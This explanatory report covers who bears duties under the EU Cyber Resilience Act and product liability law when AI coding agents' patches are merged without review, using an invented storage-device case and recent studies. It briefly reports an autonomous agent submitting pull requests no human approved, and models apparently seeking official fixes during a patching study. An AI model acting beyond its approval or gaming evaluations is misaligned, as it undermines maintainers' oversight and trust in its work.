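# Who is responsible when an automatically merged AI patch makes software vulnerable

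## What an automatically merged AI patch is and which rules apply to it

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software change, edits the files, runs the tests and submits the result with little or no step-by-step human direction. Some software projects let a tool merge such changes automatically when certain conditions are met, so a patch can reach a finished product without anyone having read it. Some of these patches contain security flaws. Software supply-chain law covers who must prevent such flaws, who must report and repair them, and who pays for the damage they cause. In the European Union, the main laws are the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for products with digital elements, and the Product Liability Directive, which entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products. The United States relies more on voluntary frameworks and on the terms under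 which its government buys software.

### From prompt to installed product

A patch of this kind usually starts with a plain-language request, such as to make a program faster. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, describes the steps that follow. The software that hosts the agent gives the AI model the request, the relevant source files, error messages, and any standing instructions that the project keeps for agents. The model plans and writes the change, and it can call tools to do things like run a command or install a package. Builds and tests then run, and their error messages go back to the model, which revises its work and tries again. Because the agent revises its work to pass the tests, a pass is weak evidence about anything the tests don't cover.

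The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code repository that other people can review before it is merged. The repository runs its own automated tests. If a person or an automated system merges the pull request, the change becomes part of the project's code, and the maintainer (the person or body that publishes an open-source project and controls its releases) eventually releases a new numbered version. Companies that use the project adopt that version, often through a second pull request in their own repository. The second pull request may change only a version number, even though the new version can contain thousands of new lines of code. The company builds the new version into its product and sells it, or sends it as an update to products that customers already own.

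Auto-merge is a repository setting, or a bot, that merges a pull request once it meets set conditions. Often the only condition is that the tests pass. A project can also require a person's approving review, so an automatic merge may still contain code that somebody has read. An unattended merge is one that no human reviewed beforehand, whoever or whatever wrote the code. This includes merges where a maintainer clicked the merge button without looking at the changes, and merges where only a second AI checked the first one's work.

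### Who wrote the patch, and who read it

How much of a patch came from AI is a separate matter. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and distinguished four degrees of involvement:

- **Assisted:** a person writes the change with an AI tool as an aid, and remains responsible for it.
- **Generated:** an AI system produces the substance, and a person submits it.
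- **Semi-autonomous:** an agent carries out a task of many steps, and a person decides whether to submit the result.
- **Autonomous:** an agent opens the pull request without any meaningful human approval of that act.

Lumping these together is, in their words, "the most common source of policy error". Their own definition of a generated contribution partly does this too, because it includes a human who reviews the code. It is clearer to use the four degrees to describe how a patch arrives at a repository and to ask separately what happens to it there.

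Whether an AI wrote a patch and whether the patch was merged automatically are separate questions. In February 2026 an autonomous agent with the account name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request at matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. No human had approved the submission, but Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it two days later under the project's ban on such contributions. A person can also write an entire patch that a bot then merges without anyone reading it.

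Jha and colleagues grade autonomy differently, by what a human must still approve. At their level 0, the human accepts each suggested line. At level 4, the agent plans, writes, tests and submits on its own, and the human approves only the finished outcome, such as the pull request. At level 5, the human approves only the policies under which the agent works, and handles exceptions. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same product can be at level 2 in one repository and level 4 in another. Auto-merge on passing tests removes the one approval that level 4 leaves to a human, so the patch is merged under a rule that someone approved, perhaps a year earlier, without anyone approving the patch itself.

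### An example from 2028

This invented case is set in 2028 so that every duty applies. A foundation publishes a free file-compression library. An outside developer tells a coding agent to make the library unpack files faster and to submit whatever passes the tests. On 1 March 2028, day 0, the agent opens a pull request. The foundation's repository runs its tests and, when they pass, merges the patch. Neither the developer nor anyone at the foundation has read it. By the measures above, the contribution is autonomous and the merge is unattended.

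In some cases, the patch's faster code skips a check on the file names in an archive, such as a ZIP file. These names can include directions to another folder, such as "../", which means "one folder up". A carefully written library rejects any name that leads out of the folder where the user is unpacking. Without this check, a crafted archive can write files outside that folder, including over the programs that run the machine. The foundation's tests include no such archive.

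The foundation publishes a new release. A company that makes home storage devices uses the library in its firmware, the software built into the device. The company's own agent opens a pull request that updates the library to the new release, and merges it unattended when the company's tests pass. The company ships the firmware in a new model with Wi-Fi, which it sells in the EU under its own brand. On day 60 (30 April 2028), attackers begin to exploit the flaw. They take over a number of devices, and some owners lose their files.

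In the terms of the Cyber Resilience Act, the company looks like a manufacturer, the foundation like an open-source software steward and the developer like a contributor. The company may also want to recover money from one of the firms that supplied the two agents.

### The bodies of rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), governs the security of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It imposes the heaviest duties on manufacturers and lighter ones on stewards, such as foundations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. People who contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible for have no duties under the CRA. Because the CRA is a regulation, it applies in every member state without needing a national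 law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published two non-binding guides to the CRA. One is its *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which the Commission's services prepared and say is not an official position. The other is a guidance document of 27 July 2026 with 67 practical examples. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the national authorities that enforce product rules will treat the guidance as their reference point. That is a sensible prediction, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively.

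A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In the EU, the CRA requires manufacturers to draw one up. In the United States, an SBOM is mostly something customers, including government agencies, can ask for in a contract.

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a catalogue of secure-development practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is not binding by itself, and companies adopt it either by choice or because a customer requires it.

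The SSDF has some force because a US federal agency can ask a vendor for an attestation before buying its software. An attestation is a signed statement about how the software was made or checked, and the company that signs it is responsible for its accuracy. Companies that don't sell to federal agencies don't have to provide one.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product, including software, without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Member states must write the directive into national law, which then binds manufacturers. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a manufacturer is also liable for a defect that an update introduces after the sale, or that arises from the lack of an update. The directive covers the injured person's claim and is separate from the obligations that the CRA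 places on manufacturers.

As a stopgap, a Commission regulation under the Radio Equipment Directive has imposed cybersecurity requirements on manufacturers of certain categories of wireless product since 1 August 2025. The Commission aims to repeal it on the day the CRA takes over.

### When each rule starts

The timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists most of the CRA dates below. A separate Commission notice, *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), also covers the start of reporting.

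| Date | Rules | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | CRA | The act enters into force, with no duties for manufacturers yet |
| 1 August 2025 | Radio equipment rules | Cybersecurity requirements begin for certain wireless products |
| 11 June 2026 | CRA | Provisions on the bodies that assess products begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | CRA | The Commission publishes its non-binding guidance |
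| 11 September 2026 | CRA | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, even in products sold earlier |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Deadline for national laws; the new rules cover products that reach the market after this date |
| 11 December 2026 | CRA | Target date for having enough assessment bodies across the member states |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA; radio equipment rules | The CRA applies in full; the radio equipment rules are due to end |

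If the company had shipped the same device in December 2026 and attackers had immediately exploited a vulnerability in it, the company would have had to report the exploitation, because Article 14 of the CRA, on reporting, would already have applied. Almost nothing else in the act would have applied to it. The security requirements for the product, the checks on third-party components and the SBOM requirement only apply from 11 December 2027, so the CRA would not yet have required the company to look for the vulnerability.

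The foundation would probably have had no duty to report. Article 24 of the CRA extends some of the reporting duties to stewards, but Article 71, in the text that cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* reproduces, sets earlier start dates only for Article 14 and the chapter on assessment bodies. On a plain reading, stewards therefore start reporting in December 2027.

Other laws would have covered part of the gap. A Wi-Fi device that reached the market in December 2026 had to meet the radio equipment rules if it belonged to one of their categories. An injured owner could have sought compensation under the new Product Liability Directive if the device reached the market after 9 December, or under the 1985 directive that it replaces if the device reached it earlier. The SSDF would have been voluntary, as it is in 2028.

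A device sold in 2026 can also come under the CRA later, if it is substantially modified on or after 11 December 2027. A substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Commission's FAQ gives the example of a smart television sold in mid-2027. A 2028 update that stops apps from crashing would not bring it under the CRA, but a 2029 update that lets it control other devices in the home would oblige the manufacturer to make it comply. How much of the product must then comply is less clear than the FAQ suggests. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July guidance, a substantial modification does not create an obligation to bring the *entire* older product into compliance.

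### Whether it matters that a machine wrote the code

The CRA's duties attach to persons and products, so using an AI agent to write code does not change who is bound. A manufacturer is a "natural or legal person" who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An agent is neither kind of person, so it cannot be the manufacturer, but a company that has an agent do the work still can. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and the definition doesn't mention where the flaw came from. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to ensure that the product meets the security requirements and to exercise due diligence over third-party components. None of these provisions makes an exception for code that no human wrote.

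People who make this point tend to cite recital 8, where the European Union describes the requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", a phrase that the Commission repeats in its FAQ. The phrase mainly means that a manufacturer may choose its own technical means of reaching the required level of security. It therefore gives the point some support, but less than it seems to, and the definitions are better evidence.

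The act mentions AI in Article 12, which deals with products that are themselves high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act, not products that an AI helped to write. The January 2026 version of the FAQ has no question on AI-written code. The Commission updated the FAQ that July, and the clarifications listed in Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) concern two other laws, on data sharing and on health data. Orrick reports that the Commission's July guidance left the interaction between the CRA and the AI Act for possible later guidance. So the conclusion that authorship is irrelevant rests on the wording of the act, and no official answer yet addresses it directly.

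After crabby-rathbun had also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, someone complained on the project's mailing list that "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". This was a fair description of SymPy's contribution policy, which assumed a human behind every patch. The CRA has no such gap, because it makes the manufacturer, not outside contributors, responsible for the whole product, including the code they contributed. According to the Commission's FAQ, if a component's developers are not bound by the CRA and do not help with a vulnerability, the manufacturer must disable the affected function, replace the component or write a patch itself.

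Authorship can still affect whether a manufacturer has done enough. Article 13(2) requires the manufacturer to assess risks and take that assessment into account from planning through maintenance, and letting agents merge code unattended creates its own risks. An authority can ask for the documents that demonstrate compliance. If the storage company can produce only a log of its agent merging the new release after the tests passed, it will struggle to show that it considered those risks.

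## Working out who is responsible for the software

The storage company has to justify its merge rule because it is a manufacturer under the CRA. The foundation merged the same patch under a similar rule but has much lighter duties, and the developer whose agent wrote the patch has none. Four questions, asked about each piece of software separately, produce these results:

1. Do users receive the software, or does it only run on someone else's servers? If it only runs remotely, the CRA usually doesn't apply.
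2. Who publishes the software and controls its releases? People who only supply code to it are contributors and have no duties.
3. Does the publisher supply it commercially? If so, the publisher is a manufacturer.
4. If not, does a legal person give the software sustained support? If so, that legal person is probably a steward. A human being who publishes free software non-commercially has no duties.

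A legal person is an organisation that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a company or a registered foundation. A natural person is a human being.

The questions come from the definitions in Article 3 of the CRA and from recitals 15, 18 and 19 in the explanatory text before the articles. The Commission interpreted both in its guidance of July 2026, numbered C(2026) 5252. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission approved only the content in July and would formally adopt the guidance once every language version was ready. Orrick treats it as already adopted, but the difference hardly matters because the guidance is not binding.

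The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), applies the same tests to many examples. Orrick's summary of the final text matches the draft on control, prices, paid support, donations and free editions.

### Product or remote service

Software is a product under the CRA if users download, install or otherwise receive it and then run it themselves. Phone apps, browser extensions and laptop programs all qualify. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a web application that people use only through a browser generally does not. If a website used the foundation's library to unpack its visitors' archives, the site's operator would therefore have no CRA duties over the missing file-name check, although data protection law might still apply. The same code in a desktop program for sale would be part of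 a product.

Under the CRA, remote software counts as part of a product if it processes data at a distance from the product, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed it or had it developed under the manufacturer's responsibility. If the storage device sent archives to the company's own server for unpacking, the server's code would be part of the device, and so would any patch that an agent merged into that code.

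Orrick reports that the final guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal build and test pipeline and the infrastructure that distributes its updates. On that reading, a coding agent that works inside the pipeline is not part of the device, but the code it merges into the firmware is.

How the software reaches the user makes little difference. In the draft, the European Commission gives the example of a network printer that can't print without drivers from the manufacturer's website, so the printer and drivers are one product. By the same logic, a phone app that owners need to set up the storage device is part of the device, and an unattended merge in the app's repository deserves as much attention as one in the firmware.

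Sharing open-source code in a public repository does not place it on the market. The draft also excludes unfinished code that people share for testing or review, which fairly describes a pull request. A company that licenses source code to a paying customer does place it on the market, even if the customer still has to adapt and compile it.

### Who publishes it and controls its releases

Recital 18 exempts people who contribute source code to free and open-source software that is "not under their responsibility". The CRA doesn't define that phrase, so the Commission's guidance is important. According to Orrick's summary of the final guidance, software is under the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. The Commission calls these people maintainers. Contributors supply code but do not control the releases, the plan for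 future work or the project's governance.

Neither "maintainer" nor "contributor" is a legal category in the CRA's articles. A maintainer may be a manufacturer or a steward, or may have no duties at all, depending on the remaining questions. A contributor has no CRA duties for the project, however much of the code they wrote.

The draft added a rule that matters for automatic merging, and the final guidance keeps it. Technical permissions such as commit access, the right to write changes directly into a repository, are not enough to make someone responsible for the software. Large projects often give commit access to dozens of people, and without this rule each of them might have to ask whether they were responsible for the whole project. Commit access can still be evidence of responsibility, but a person who has it, decides what goes into each release and publishes the release looks like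 a maintainer because of the decisions and the publishing.

According to Orrick, a company that builds an open-source library into its product does not become responsible for the library's own compliance. Its duties concern its own product, and they include the due diligence on the library that Article 13(5) requires. The storage company can therefore be fully responsible for a device that contains the flaw without being responsible for the foundation's project.

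### Whether the supply is commercial

The CRA covers products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include products supplied free of charge. Under recital 18, however, supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it.

To benefit, the software must be open source, meaning that its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it and its source code is public. Code that only paying customers can see doesn't qualify, whatever its licence. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), an industry group's response, welcomes a change from the draft that accepts common ways of sharing code upstream, in the original project, or downstream, in versions that others build from it.

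A publisher that charges for software, or for some of its features, is a manufacturer. Earning money through the software in other ways can also make the publisher a manufacturer. Under the European Commission's draft, a free marketplace app through which users buy goods is commercial, as is a free VPN (a tool that routes internet traffic through another server) whose users can pay for extra servers. A free fitness app is also commercial if people must hand over personal data for targeted advertising to use it.

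Paid support is harder to classify because recitals 15 and 18 suggest different answers. Recital 15 lists charging for technical support as a sign of commercial activity unless the fee only recovers actual costs. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary from March, follows that wording and treats support fees above cost as an exception to the exemption for free software. The Commission relies more on recital 18, and asks whether people must pay to get the software itself, including its maintenance. Its draft guidance treats a free command-line tool as outside the market even though its publisher sells optional training and installation help, but treats an operating system whose paid version includes technical assistance as on the market. Orrick reports that the final guidance reaches the same result for optional support. A publisher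 who profits from separate support contracts can rely on the guidance for now, but an opponent could cite recital 15 in court.

The Commission is more lenient with individuals. A person who bundles support with access to the software is not acting commercially if they charge only enough to recover actual costs. Under the draft, these costs include reasonable living expenses.

Recital 15 mentions donations above cost as a sign of commercial activity, but exempts donations accepted without the intention of making a profit. The Commission gives priority to the intention, so a donation link doesn't make a project commercial even if the money exceeds the project's costs. Donations count as a price when the publisher gives current releases or security updates only to donors. Under the draft, the same applies when donors are guaranteed security fixes, even if the source code is open to everyone.

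Who pays for development does not determine who is responsible for the software. In an example from the Commission's draft, a manufacturer pays an individual developer to add a feature to a free project. The developer publishes the feature for everyone and has not placed anything on the market. The manufacturer must still exercise due diligence if it uses the result. Paying for an AI agent to write the feature should make no difference either, although the draft has no such example.

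Non-profit organisations have a separate exemption. The open-source software they publish does not count as being on the market, even when the software earns money, if the organisation's structure ensures that all its earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives. The draft gives the example of a browser that earns money from partnerships with search engines.

Many publishers offer a free "community" edition alongside a paid edition with nearly the same code. The Commission treats the two as different products, and the publisher counts as a manufacturer only for the paid one. A publisher has a steward's duties for the free edition if it is an organisation, but no duties if it is an individual. The table applies these rules to software that qualifies as open source.

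| How the publisher supplies the software | If the publisher is a human being | If the publisher is an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for it or for some features | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, unless the non-profit exemption applies |
| Offers a free edition beside a paid one | No duties for the free edition | Steward of the free edition |
| Offers it free and sells optional support separately | No duties | Steward, if it meets the definition |
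| Offers it free and accepts voluntary donations | Usually no duties | Usually a steward, if it meets the definition |
| Gives security updates only to donors | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, unless the non-profit exemption applies |

### Whether an organisation stands behind it

Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose or objective includes systematic and sustained support for the development of specific open-source software. It must also ensure the software's viability. The software must be "intended for commercial activities", which includes use inside other companies' paid products. Article 24 lists a steward's duties.

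Under Recital 19, sustained support includes hosting the source code, running the project's development platform, governing the project and steering its development. Companies can be stewards, as can charities and foundations. In an example from the European Commission's draft, a company that publishes a free JavaScript library for building user interfaces, and also uses it in a paid product, is the library's steward. The same company can be the manufacturer of one program and the steward of another, and a foundation that hosts 200 projects may be the steward of only some of them.

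The draft also accepts that some stewards never work on the code, and instead manage a project's brand, write its governance rules, organise events or collect donations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever has primary control over releases is responsible. As a result, one project can probably have both a volunteer maintainer, who decides on releases and has no CRA duties, and a foundation that is its steward.

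It is unclear how much support an organisation must give to count as a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition had asked the Commission to confirm that organisations giving only incidental support are not stewards, and it says the final guidance leaves this concern unresolved. The word "systematically" in Article 3(14) supports the Coalition's reading. It would be hard to say that a company that fixes a bug in someone else's library once a year supports the library systematically or keeps it viable.

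### An agent that can merge code

No provision of the CRA deals with an agent that holds merge rights, so its position must be inferred. An agent cannot be a manufacturer, and it cannot be a steward either, because a steward must be a legal person. Recital 18 also describes contributors as natural or legal persons. An agent therefore has no role of its own under the CRA, and the useful question is who exercises control through it.

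If the foundation lets an agent decide which patches to merge, the foundation keeps primary control under the Commission's test, because it still publishes the library and can change the agent's instructions or withdraw its access. A human volunteer with the same permission would not become responsible for the library on that ground alone. It would be strange if giving the permission to a software tool made the tool's supplier, or the person who installed it, responsible.

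Whoever configured the agent is often the publisher too, but not always. A contractor might write detailed instructions for the foundation's merge agent and then move on to other work. The agent would accept or reject hundreds of patches based on those instructions, but the foundation would decide whether to keep using them and what to release, so the contractor's position is close to a contributor's. That would change if the contractor kept the only password to the account that publishes releases and decided alone when to use it, because the contractor would then control what the public receives.

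A harder case is a project that agents run almost entirely. One agent writes patches and another merges them. A third decides when to make a release, numbers it and uploads it. The person who set this up two years ago has not looked at it since. One could argue that nobody "exercises" primary control here, and so nobody is responsible for the software, because exercising control suggests actually making decisions and this person only has the power to make them.

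That argument is weak because the person chose the instructions for each release, owns the account it goes through, and can stop it. Similarly, the owner of a vending machine sells the drinks even while asleep. Accepting the argument would also let a publisher escape the CRA by being less attentive, which is hard to reconcile with a law about security.

In practice, the uncertainty affects only free software with an organisation behind it. Anyone who sells software under their own name is the manufacturer, even if agents did all the work. If a human being publishes software non-commercially, there are no CRA duties on either reading. A foundation that owns the project's name, hosts its code and pays for the agents is probably a steward, because hosting and governance both appear in recital 19. A company that only donates computing time probably is not, though the Commission left the position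 of such supporters open.

Anyone deciding such a case should find out who owns the repository and the account that publishes releases, who holds the signing keys, who pays for the agents and who can switch them off. Usually these facts will point to the same person or organisation. Very occasionally they may point to nobody, for instance if the only maintainer has died and the agents are running on prepaid credit. The CRA then binds nobody at the project, and a manufacturer that uses the software must deal with any flaw in its own product without help.

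### Roles in the storage-device example

The example leaves a few facts open, so we assume that the foundation is a registered legal person, charges nothing for the library, and maintains it for companies to use in their products.

| Party | Role under the CRA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside developer | Contributor, with no duties | Submitted a patch but controls no releases |
| The developer's agent and the company's agent | None | Neither is a natural or legal person |
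| Foundation | Steward of the library | Publishes and supports it without supplying it commercially |
| Storage company | Manufacturer of the device, including its firmware | Sells the device under its own brand |
| Suppliers of the two agents | None for the library or the device | They neither publish the library nor sell the device |
| Owners of the devices | None | They only use the product |

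A supplier that sells a coding tool for installation on customers' computers may be the manufacturer of that tool, but this doesn't make it the manufacturer of the code the tool generates. Whether the supplier owes the storage company anything depends mainly on contract and liability law.

Suppose the foundation had given the developer commit access a year earlier, and the developer's agent had used that access to merge the patch. The developer would still be a contributor, because the foundation would still control the releases. The foundation would have to explain more about whom it trusts with its repository, but its role would be the same.

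Suppose instead that the library has both a free and a paid edition. An ordinary company that published both would be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. A single unattended merge could put the same flaw into both, and the company would then have a manufacturer's full duties for the paid edition and a steward's lighter duties for the free one. If both editions come from the same repository, it would make little sense to run a careful merge process for only one of them.

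The foundation, however, could sell the paid edition and remain a steward if all its earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives. This exemption covers only open-source software, so it would not apply if the foundation shared the paid edition's source code only with its customers. It would also be unlikely to cover a separate, profit-making company that the foundation set up to sell the edition.

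If the maintainer is one volunteer and there is no foundation, nobody at the project has duties under the CRA. This remains true if the volunteer accepts donations or if the storage company pays them to make unpacking faster. If the volunteer sold a paid edition, they would become the manufacturer of that edition, but the free edition would stay outside the CRA. An organisation that began to host and govern the project could become its steward, even if the volunteer remained in charge of releases.

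None of these changes affects the storage company, which sells the device under its own name and remains its manufacturer. But if the company published its own version of the library and controlled the releases, it would need to answer the four questions for that version as well. Another firm that substantially modified the finished devices and resold them could also become a manufacturer.

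## Estimating the risk of merging without human review

The storage company has a legal duty to assess the risk of its merge rule, and the foundation would be wise to do the same. Both need four numbers: how many patches agents submit, what share of them nobody reviews, what share contain a security flaw, and what share of those flaws get past the automated checks. Each can count its own patches and start from research on public repositories for the other three numbers. But much of that research covers agents from 2025, and some of the most striking figures measure something narrower than they seem to.

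### How often agents' changes escape review

Two studies look contradictory. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) found that 43.1% to 56.2% of one kind of agent pull request merged without external review. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) found that only 0.24% of merged pull requests had an automated approver. Both used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, and nearly all their data comes from 2025.

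Soualhi and Suleiman began with 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, including 2,574 by humans, in repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. Their headline range covers only pull requests that change both an application's code and its infrastructure files, such as the scripts that test and deploy it. These made up about 4.5% of the AI agents' pull requests. The researchers paired each one with a pull request of similar size, by the same agent, that changed only application code, and dropped those without a good match. The 43.1% is therefore a share of 687 pull requests from AIDev, and the 56.2% is a share of 80 from a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M.

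The patch in our example touches only application code, so the study's figures for that kind of change fit it better. Among the matched pull requests that changed only application code, 47.2% in AIDev and 42.5% in MOSAIC-3M merged without external review, compared with 79.27% and 49.01% of all agent pull requests. OpenAI's agent Codex accounted for 90.2% of the unreviewed merges in AIDev, so the 79.27% figure mostly reflects how people used one product.

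Here, "without external review" means that no human other than the pull request's author left a comment or a formal review. Someone may still have read the code. A maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without comment leaves the same record as one who never looks, and a developer who checks the agent's work on their own computer before submitting it may leave no record of that check. The figures therefore probably overstate unattended merges. There is also an error in the other direction because, as Chung and Hassan point out, the logs don't show whether a review was thorough or a 30-second "looks good to me".

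Chung and Hassan examined 29,585 pull requests that had reached an outcome and classified the account behind each merge as human or automated. Automated accounts performed 54 merges. In 33 of these, a human had reviewed the change before the bot merged it; the other 21 had no recorded review. But a person who clicks the merge button without looking counts as a human approver in this study, so the 0.24% figure is very weak evidence about review. In the same data, 76.5% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools skipped the review stage, which is close to Soualhi and Suleiman's figure for AIDev.

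Agents' work also gets less review than people's. In Soualhi and Suleiman's matched human group, only about a fifth of pull requests merged without external review. The study also covers 2,232 pull requests by outsiders who, like the developer in our example, had no right to change the repository. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human ones and 63.6% of the agents'. The abstract reports this as a 63.7% reduction in the *odds* of review, after adjusting for things like size, which sounds much bigger than a gap of 19 percentage points.

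Maintainers also seem to look harder at a patch when it is openly about security. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. These merged less often than agents' other pull requests and took longer to review. The patch in our example was presented as a way to make unpacking faster, so it would not have attracted that attention.

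These comparisons depend on knowing which pull requests came from agents. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) searched infrastructure changes up to May 2026 for traces of agents, such as co-author lines. After removing ordinary bots, they found signs of an agent in 12.3% of the pull requests that looked human. Studies that rely on labels therefore probably undercount agents, and their human baselines may include some AI work.

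Practice has also changed since 2025. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that the share of "vibe coding" sessions, in which people leave the coding to the agent, rose from under 20% in February to over 50% within months. The study covers users of a single tool and the finding concerns writing rather than review, but there is little reason to expect people to read more of the code when they write less of it.

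An organisation that knows its own merge rules can mostly ignore these percentages. The storage company's rule is to automatically merge every library update that passes the tests, so 100% of those updates are merged without human review.

### How often the code is unsafe

The most reassuring evidence comes from ordinary patches in real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by humans, all from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan took the 8,933 that contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code and searched their added lines for patterns that often indicate a security weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. The agents' pull requests less often contained hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written directly into the code (0.9% against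 2.2%), and code that runs text as a program (0.2% against 0.8%). No type of weakness was significantly more common in the work of the five agents taken together.

Products vary widely around the average. Claude Code had a suspicious pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, about twice the human rate. But its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for humans, so each had more code in which a problem could appear. People also choose which tasks to give each agent, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

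A bigger problem for our purposes is that this kind of search looks for bad lines that are present, whereas the patch in our example is dangerous because a check is missing. Kraishan's search for path traversal, the weakness in the example, only flags code that joins pieces of a file path inside a command that opens a file, so the patch could easily have counted as clean. The 2.9% is a rate of visible warning signs, some of them harmless, and leaves out flaws that depend on context.

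Other scans produce higher numbers in different units. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools, with the highest rates in Python code. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the scanner Semgrep produced 853 findings in 675 pull requests, with path traversal among the common types. The average pull request does not necessarily have more than one flaw, because a single pull request can produce many findings and a finding is only a warning.

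Benchmarks give much worse results. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, produced secure code 68% of the time, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) contrasts these results with the models' near-perfect syntax, so code that runs properly may still be unsafe. The results call for some caution because Veracode sells security testing. More importantly, they come from security tasks, and most patches are not security tasks. GPT-5.5's 32% failure rate is therefore not a suitable estimate of an average patch's flaw rate in a risk assessment.

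### When the patch is itself a security fix

A company might reasonably want to merge security fixes automatically, since delay leaves its customers exposed. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, suggests caution. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. They chose flaws that were probably too new to be in the models' training data and whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths.

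The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, varied the instructions and working conditions. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw, as real bug reports sometimes do. The two models made 6,480 attempts in total, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to look for the official fix. The results for the other 6,080 appear in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

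| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the software behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean repairs rose to 31% when the models were given correct information about the flaw and its fix, and fell to 15% when the information was incorrect. More than a third of the successful repairs were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the models often filtered certain characters out of the input, which blocked the known attack but left the dangerous component within reach of other inputs. On its research page, 1Password puts the share of robust repairs at only 17%.

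These results are poor, but they don't give a flaw rate for ordinary patches, because the researchers picked six difficult cases and success varied a lot between them. The 53.9% also combines failed repairs with new flaws. A failed repair leaves the software about as vulnerable as before, although people may wrongly believe it's safe, while a new flaw makes it more vulnerable. Only the new flaws are comparable to what happened in our example.

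The grading is another weak point. The two models graded the patches, and the researchers averaged their grades and brought in humans where the models disagreed. After publication, critics suggested that the default settings and cost limits had held the models back, and 1Password acknowledges this. Better tools might well do better, but for now, a fix that passes the test for one known attack is not good evidence that the flaw is gone.

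### How agents copy flaws that are already there

The flaw rate also depends on the repository. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether unsafe code in a project leads agents to write more of it. They deleted the code at 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw (an error that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't) had once existed, then asked an agent to write it again.

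Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check. The researchers then built the software with the model's code and ran an input known to trigger the original flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed this test 91.0% of the time when the similar code included the check and 42.0% of the time when it did not. Across five models, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25.0 to 49.0.

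The 35.4 figure is a difference between two success rates, so it isn't a flaw rate either. It comes from only five projects, at 20 places where somebody had already made a mistake. But the task was the same in both versions, so the study is good evidence that the surrounding code *causes* agents to write flaws, which surveys of public repositories can't show.

The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need to read the other code. In 96 tasks to write a new web application next to existing ones, unsafe neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with no neighbours. Path traversal was one of the three weaknesses that spread most in these tests. If the foundation's library already had another unpacking routine without the file-name check, the agent would have been more likely to leave the check out of the new one.

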